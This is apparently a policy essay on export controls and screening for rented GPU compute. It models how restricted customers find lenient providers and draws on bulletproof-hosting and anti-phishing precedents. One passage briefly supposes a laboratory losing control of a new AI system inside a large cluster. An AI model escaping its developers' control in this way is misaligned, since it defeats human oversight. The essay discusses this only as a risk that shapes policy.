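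This is good evidence that small groups can do harm with models they didn't train, but much weaker evidence about rented GPUs. The FBI identifies the models but not the machines that ran them. An attacker who reaches DeepSeek through an API needs only an ordinary computer, because the GPUs belong to whoever runs the model.

Some attackers didn't pay for the model either. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found groups that stole the keys to other people's AI accounts and used those accounts to search for more keys. Amazon also described a campaign that used live deepfakes to defeat identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Live deepfakes could also work against a GPU cloud that verifies its customers by video.

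Rented GPUs could still have played an unseen part. A reseller that offers an open model has to run it somewhere, and a small cloud would be a natural choice. An attacker might also rent a server to hide prompts from the model's developer, or to use a modified model that no API offers. At Runpod's price, three hours on eight H100s would cost about $70. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) warns that attackers may host their infrastructure on cloud platforms, but the warning covers servers in general, most of which have no GPU.

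An API is usually cheaper for an attacker who needs a model only occasionally, because a rented server costs the same when it is idle. Renting becomes more attractive if API companies get better at spotting and closing abusive accounts.

The NCSC said the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability and were easy to detect. It also said that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

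### The case for watching only large clusters

Someone has to train a capable model before anyone can misuse it on eight GPUs. The Artex attackers relied on models from a few well-known developers and could not have trained their own on any number of GPUs rented from small clouds. A government that can influence which models those developers train and release can affect every later user. This would cost far less and achieve more than checking each person who rents a server.

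New dangers also tend to appear first in the largest models. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* links the change in risk to progress in frontier models, not to cheap hardware. If a laboratory lost control of a new system, it would most likely happen inside a very large cluster, because the system would exist only there. Large clusters are also where a developer could run hundreds of thousands of agents, perhaps to speed up its own AI research.

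The small end of the market may matter even less in future. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped laboratories used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their share. If those two had a fifth of the total and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equivalent to 30 of the 10,000-GPU clusters in the tables.

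On this view, decentralised training is a distraction. It was a thousand times behind the frontier in 2025, it wastes compute, and anyone rich enough to make it work could usually get a proper data centre.

### The case against relying on cluster size

A threshold on cluster size measures how fast a developer could train a model, so it doesn't cover what people do with the model afterwards. No plausible threshold would have caught the Artex attackers, even if each had rented a server. Once a developer publishes the weights, the amount of hardware needed to cause harm depends on the task, and better techniques keep lowering it.

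Cluster thresholds can also miss large training runs. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required cloud companies to report clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. That is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would have been far below the threshold, although it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in ten months. The order tried to catch such runs by also requiring developers to report them, but that relied on developers being honest.

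DiLoCo widens the gap because it removes the need for both the single cluster and the fast network. Thresholds on total training FLOP would cover scattered runs in principle, but Ansari notes that no regulator can independently check whether a developer has avoided them by splitting up a run. Fine-tuning and distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers), which Ansari also mentions, can each produce a capable model with little new compute.

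Epoch AI doubts that decentralised training will reach the frontier, but expects it to produce larger open models that are not very far behind. It concludes that such projects limit the size of model that regulators can control by watching large data centres. A model that trails the frontier by a year or two may still be dangerous, particularly if defenders are slow to fix the weaknesses it can exploit.

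### Which risks each argument fits

The first argument applies to risks that depend on being at the frontier, such as a laboratory building a system that it can't control. The arithmetic gives no reason to think that a tenant with 8, 100 or 758 GPUs could build such a system from scratch in a useful time. A tenant with 10,000 could train something like the frontier models of a few years ago. A government worried about new capabilities can therefore reasonably ignore most small rentals.

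The second argument fits hacking, fraud and other misuse of existing models, but it is less clear that GPU controls are the answer. A threshold low enough to cover eight GPUs would also cover almost every start-up that rents a server, and it would miss an attacker using a stolen API key. Careful decisions about which weights to release, monitoring by API companies and better security for potential victims would probably do more to reduce the harm.

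Competition with China doesn't fit neatly under either. A Chinese company can serve a chatbot to millions of people almost as well from 10,000 GPUs in small groups as from 10,000 in one building. It can also train on the scattered GPUs, with a moderate loss of efficiency. Total compute therefore matters more to such a company than the size of any cluster, but small providers have a limited share of the world's compute, which restricts how much it could rent from them.

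## Whether more providers means more enforcement points or more gaps

More providers make it easier for a hacker who wants eight GPUs to find the one willing provider he needs. But a Chinese company that wants 8,000 H100s has to spread them across at least 11 sites to stay under the November 2026 rule's threshold at each. If the same chips belong to more and smaller firms, the company has to rent from more of them, and any of them might notice something and report it.

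### A customer that needs one provider

Suppose each provider wrongly accepts a restricted customer with probability *p*, and the customer applies to *n* providers. The chance that all of them refuse is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance that one provider wrongly accepts | 10 providers | 100 providers | 300 providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
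| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

In a market of 300 providers, a restricted customer's chance of being accepted by at least one stays below 10 per cent only if each provider wrongly accepts no more than about one restricted customer in 2,800. A firm with ten employees is unlikely to be that accurate.

This search model assumes that providers make their mistakes independently. If they all buy the same screening software, they will all refuse or all accept the customer, depending on whether the software's data includes the customer's Chinese parent. The customer's chance of being accepted then stays at 5 per cent however many providers it tries, but a customer who gets past the software at one provider can get past it at all of them.

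Providers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose 95 out of 100 never make a mistake and five accept anyone. The average error rate is still 5 per cent, and a customer who picks ten providers at random has a 42 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. But a customer who has read a guide to renting GPUs without identity checks can go straight to one of them.

The model also leaves out what happens after a refusal. If a provider that refuses a customer reports it with probability *r*, and one report is enough to make every other provider refuse too, the customer's chance of getting in is at most

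*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

With *p* at 5 per cent and *r* at only 10 per cent, this comes to 34 per cent, even with unlimited providers. Without reporting, 100 providers would have to cut their error rate from 5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent to match that figure.

### A customer that needs many providers

Now suppose a customer has to use *k* providers at once, and each detects and reports it with probability *d*. The chance that at least one does so is

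1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*

If *d* is 10 per cent, a customer's chance of exposure is 10 per cent with one provider and 69 per cent with 11.

This exposure model works only if one report leads to action against the whole arrangement. If a provider instead closes the account and tells nobody, the customer loses on average about one of its 11 rentals, or a tenth of its GPUs, and looks for a replacement. Sharing information between providers therefore matters more here than any one provider's accuracy.

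The providers' chances of noticing a problem are probably not independent here either. If the company's documents are in order, all 11 providers see the same unremarkable customer, so *d* could be close to zero for each. In that case, 11 providers would be no more likely to report the company than one.

A customer can also choose its providers, so a growing market can help it avoid being reported even if it has to use many at once. Suppose 5 per cent of providers never report anyone, and each of the rest has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the customer. If the customer needs 11 providers, a market of 100 has only five that never report. It has to use six others, which gives it a 47 per cent chance of being reported. A market of 300 has 15 providers that never report, so the customer can use only those and its chance of being reported falls to zero.

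The percentages are illustrative, but they help sort real customers. Someone running an open model as a hacking agent fits the search model, because they need only one server. The company with 8,000 GPUs at 11 sites fits the exposure model. A company serving a chatbot from many small clusters falls in between, because it needs many providers but can lose one without much disruption.

Neither model fits a customer like ByteDance that wants 36,000 chips in one place. Few providers can supply that many, so *n* is small, and the deal involves lenders, server makers and others who may ask questions. A government can examine each of these deals individually.

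### What happened with web hosts and domain names

Web hosting also has small firms, resellers and marketplaces, and it has dealt with unwanted customers for much longer than GPU rental has. Hosts respond to abuse in very different ways. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) describes some that remove malicious content within hours and "bulletproof" hosts that seem to ignore every complaint.

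Abuse is often concentrated at a few providers. *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (Clayton, Moore and Christin, 2015) reviews a study of infected computers at the 200 largest internet service providers, in which ten providers accounted for 30 per cent of all spam and 50 for more than half. This seems to support the view that a few firms are lenient while many are careful.

Large hosting companies have more abuse partly because they have more customers. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (2017) found that the number of internet addresses a host used for websites had a large effect on its count of phishing sites, which imitate banks and other companies to steal passwords. Abuse was also spread across many hosts. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017) found at least one phishing site at 968 shared-hosting companies and none at 291. A regulator that only counted Chinese-linked tenants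 could likewise mistake the largest GPU cloud for the most careless. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) proposes limits on hosts' rates of abuse, which account for each host's size.

Careless providers can improve quickly. Researchers showed the main Dutch internet providers how their infection rates compared, and two had much higher rates than the rest. Staff at both used the results to get more resources from management, and within months the two had matched or overtaken the others. This worked because the comparison embarrassed the firms, but it wouldn't embarrass a bulletproof host.

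Action against one provider has usually moved the problem elsewhere. In November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company that knowingly served criminals. Industry observers found that spam worldwide fell by 50 to 75 per cent, but McColo's customers rebuilt their networks within a few weeks.

The same pattern is even clearer in domain names. The registry for China's .cn addresses began checking buyers' identities, limited the number of domains per person and raised its price tenfold. Abusive registrations almost stopped, and the spammers moved to Russia's .ru. When eNom, one of the largest registrars, disabled domains linked to fake pharmacies, the owners moved their other domains to competing registrars before eNom could disable those too. The researchers who measured both cases concluded that such measures would have to be global to have much effect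 on spammers. The .cn checks were very effective, but only at .cn, as the search model would predict if one provider reduced its own *p* to almost zero.

### Inside a marketplace for abusive customers

The closest parallel to GPU rental is MaxiDed, a marketplace for bulletproof hosting that Dutch and Thai police shut down in 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) analysed seven years of records from MaxiDed's seized servers.

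MaxiDed had no network of its own. Fourteen outside merchants listed servers on its site and stated what kinds of abuse they allowed. When a customer paid, the merchant rented the server from an ordinary hosting company. Customers saw only MaxiDed's name, and the hosting company usually saw only the merchant. In most cases the merchants don't seem to have been registered resellers. Public records showed that the host had passed the IP address on to somebody else for only 24 per cent of a sample of servers at reputable hosts, and none of the records named MaxiDed.

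The servers came from 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of those supplied half of the abuse-permitting servers that MaxiDed sold, and 57 supplied 80 per cent. Noroozian and colleagues doubted that putting pressure on the top 15 would work, because the merchants had hundreds of alternatives. The merchants were a narrower target, since two of them offered 89 per cent of these servers, but nobody outside MaxiDed could easily have identified them.

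Hosts noticed some of the abuse and cut off at most 23 per cent of the abuse-permitting servers before the rental ended. If that rate applied independently to each server, a customer with 11 servers would have had a 94 per cent chance of losing at least one. Yet the business survived for years, because the hosts weren't acting together and losing a server rarely led to anything worse. Customers rented for short periods and treated servers as disposable, and those doing the riskiest things lost a median of six days' use.

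MaxiDed's records also suggest what evasion costs. Servers sold with abuse permitted cost 40 to 54 per cent more than similar ordinary ones. A restricted customer paying 50 per cent more than the March 2026 H100 contract price of $2.35 an hour would pay about $3.53, still far below the most expensive hyperscaler's list price.

The market has since fragmented. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) reports that newcomers have replaced the dominant firms. But a market with many sellers can still depend on a few suppliers. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* describes a German company that provides network connections and data-centre services to many high-risk hosts, including the sanctioned Aeza Group. Intel 471 and Recorded Future both sell security services, but their accounts are consistent with MaxiDed's records.

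### Whether competitors share what they know

Phishing is a good test of the assumption that one firm's report will reach the others. Banks hire "take-down" companies to get fake bank websites removed. These companies expected to do so within hours, but the sites lasted a few days on average, according to *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, the researchers' own account on Light Blue Touchpaper.

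The delay arose partly because competing take-down companies didn't share their lists. A company that learned of a site imitating a rival's client had no contract to remove it, and didn't tell the rival. In Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, Moore says that more than a third of the pages imitating banks were unknown to the company hired to protect the bank. CircleID (2008) quotes Moore's co-author Richard Clayton as saying that sites lasted two days longer on average when a company found them some time after somebody else had.

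The researchers estimated that this put an extra $326 million a year at risk, a figure that Shostack + Friends (2008) quotes from their blog. They called their model "rough and ready", and the estimate covers only two companies' data. Still, everyone agreed that these firms should be removing the sites, and the firms' clients were losing money. GPU clouds have less reason to cooperate, because a tenant that one cloud refuses is revenue for another. Without a legal duty to report, the 69 per cent in the exposure model is therefore much too optimistic.

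### Banks, and the temptation to drop customers

The most encouraging precedent comes from payments for goods advertised in spam. Researchers bought some of these goods, mostly medicines, and traced where the money went. The sellers used only 13 banks, and three of them handled 95 per cent of the payments. Finding a new bank took a seller time and money, whereas a new domain name cost very little.

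In 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk. Pharmacies had to be more substantial companies to accept its cards, and Visa could fine a bank for serving an unsuitable one. This gave banks a reason to look for such pharmacies, so Visa didn't have to find every one itself. Brand owners could also make undercover purchases and complain about the seller. Banks closed the accounts and the sellers looked for new ones, but Clayton and colleagues report that sustained complaints had a considerable effect on the illegal trade.

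Such penalties may lead a bank to refuse a whole class of customers instead of checking each one, a practice known as de-risking. Money-transfer firms are a familiar example of customers refused this way. Clayton and colleagues' review covers the effect of Visa's policy on illegal sellers, but not how many lawful pharmacies lost their accounts.

GPU clouds would have the same incentive, because checking a small customer can cost more than the customer brings in. A small cloud that could lose its chip supply over one mistake might turn away anyone with a Chinese surname or a Hong Kong office, including companies it could legally serve. Those customers would then go to less careful providers, where their presence would make restricted customers harder to spot. Limiting full checks to large orders avoids most of this problem.

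### Where GPUs differ

GPU servers are far more expensive than the servers in these cases. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* notes that heavily abused hosts often offer very cheap servers, which attract both honest and malicious customers. MaxiDed's total revenue over seven years was $3.4 million, enough to buy about 12 H100 servers. A new bulletproof host or GPU reseller can start with almost nothing by renting from others, but the GPUs must belong to someone who owns hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and can lose access to more hardware.

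The chips are also scarce. MaxiDed's merchants sold only a fifth of the abuse-permitting packages they offered, so a customer who lost one could easily find another. In 2026, by contrast, many GPU providers had sold out. Scarcity does little to stop a customer who needs only a few GPUs. If 150 of 300 providers have no free chips and each of the others has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accepting the customer, the chance that at least one accepts falls only from 95 to 78 per cent. But a tenant that loses 10,000 GPUs, unlike McColo's customers, may wait months for replacements.

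Scarcity also affects providers' incentive to screen customers. A cloud with a waiting list loses little revenue by refusing a suspicious customer, but one with idle chips and a loan to repay may screen customers less carefully. Enforcement that relies on providers' caution would be weakest in a slump, when capacity is also easiest to find.

Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors of AI chips, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but describe a worldwide network of smaller resellers below them in the supply chain. A web host can buy ordinary servers from many more suppliers.

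Other differences make GPU enforcement harder. Spam and phishing have victims who complain. Most governments also treat phishing as a crime, whereas a provider that rents GPUs to Alibaba may be obeying its own country's laws, so the United States can't count on local police to close it.

### Four places to put the duty

A government could make the chip maker, the owner, the platform or the tenant-facing seller responsible for keeping restricted customers out. The tenant-facing seller is the firm that contracts with the tenant. It may also be the owner or the platform, but on an exchange like SF Compute's it could be an outside firm that buys GPU time and resells it.

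| Who has the duty | Reach | Knowledge | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nearly all advanced chips | First buyers, but rarely tenants | Low per chip | Little control after the sale |
| Owner | Every rented chip, across hundreds of firms | The machines and the next firm in the chain | Moderate, but heavy for small owners | May not know the tenant |
| Platform | All the hosts or suppliers that use it | Accounts, payments and often jobs | Low per host | Owns little that a government can withhold |
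| Tenant-facing seller | Only its own customers | The tenant's identity and order | High for small sellers with many customers | Can close and reopen under a new name |

Clayton and colleagues suggest asking four questions before acting on a concentration: whether it is real, why it exists, how people will respond and whether anyone has the power and incentive to act. For chip making, the answers to the first two favour acting. The concentration is real, as Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories in the world that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. It exists because advanced chips are extremely hard to make, whereas spammers may favour a particular registrar just because it is the cheapest.

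Buyers can turn to resellers or second-hand chips, and Nvidia has limited leverage over a provider once the chips are installed. Under current law, Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they know of a planned diversion, though they do have to follow up on warning signs. Making them liable for every later tenant would give them a duty they couldn't carry out.

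Chips that stop working without a renewed licence would extend the maker's control, but Ansari says they still need research and development. He also expects many countries to reject a system that lets one government disable their computers remotely.

**Owner.** An owner usually knows less about the tenant than the seller does, but it has expensive equipment at a known site and will probably want to buy more, so the threat of penalties is credible. BIS also has legal authority over foreign owners, because US export rules continue to apply to the chips after resale. It can impose civil penalties by itself, but arrests depend on the Justice Department and extradition. Avellar and Grunewald warn that following chips through foreign companies may be impractical without help from local governments.

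Owners could meet their duty by leasing only to sellers that check tenants, keep records and can identify the user of a particular server on request. Visa similarly made banks answerable for the merchants they chose to serve, and the banks had more to lose than the merchants did. But only 13 banks were in the spam trade, while hundreds of companies own GPUs, so BIS would have to concentrate on the larger owners.

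A marketplace can check a tenant once for thousands of hosts, which is far less work than having each host do it. It can also add up how much a tenant rents across its hosts. Noroozian and colleagues concluded that taking down MaxiDed's platform, or raising its costs, was more promising than pursuing its many suppliers, but they expected its merchants to survive by moving to other marketplaces. A GPU marketplace that owns no chips could similarly move abroad, and its hosts could follow.

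The **tenant-facing seller** is the only firm in the chain that can always ask the tenant for ownership documents before the rental starts. It can also cut off one tenant without harming others, and Ansari rates this kind of access control as usable now. But there may be hundreds of such sellers, and each earns money by accepting customers. Avellar and Grunewald rate stronger customer checks as only moderately effective and note that these checks screen buyers beforehand but can't monitor them later. BIS also lacks enough money to supervise so many firms. The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, which Avellar and Grunewald say wouldn't fully close the gap.

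The best arrangement is probably for the seller that deals directly with the tenant to do the checking, and for the owner to be held responsible for choosing a seller that does it. A marketplace would count as the seller for all its hosts. The chip maker would keep the narrower job of knowing its buyers and refusing to supply owners that break the rules. A reseller that closes and reopens under another name would then have to persuade an owner to take the risk of supplying it again.

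### Small firms and non-US chips

Any of these duties could drive out small firms if it had a high fixed cost. Suppose compliance costs $100,000 a year and every H100 earns $2.35 an hour all year. An owner with 5,000 GPUs would spend about 0.1 per cent of its revenue on compliance. One with 64 would spend almost 8 per cent, and one with a single eight-GPU server about 61 per cent.

A market with fewer providers can be easier to abuse. In the earlier example of 95 careful providers and five that accept anyone, suppose the duty drives out 40 of the careful ones and the lenient five ignore it. A customer who tries ten of the remaining 60 at random then has a 61 per cent chance of finding a lenient one, up from 42 per cent. A government would do better to exempt small rentals and focus on finding the lenient five.

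Some foreign providers might also respond by buying chips that contain no US technology. US legal obligations apply to a Malaysian cloud only because its chips contain that technology, and Ansari notes that export controls would lose leverage if advanced chip making became less concentrated. The US government also has a commercial reason to avoid such a switch. In its announcement of the remote-access rule, BIS says the United States is committed to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate purposes.

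How much such a shift would matter depends on the aim of the controls. If a Chinese company has to rent slower chips because providers with Nvidia chips won't serve it, the controls have at least partly succeeded in denying it computing power. But if a provider gives up American chips to avoid reporting its customers, Washington loses its main way of learning about any of them, including those with no connection to China.
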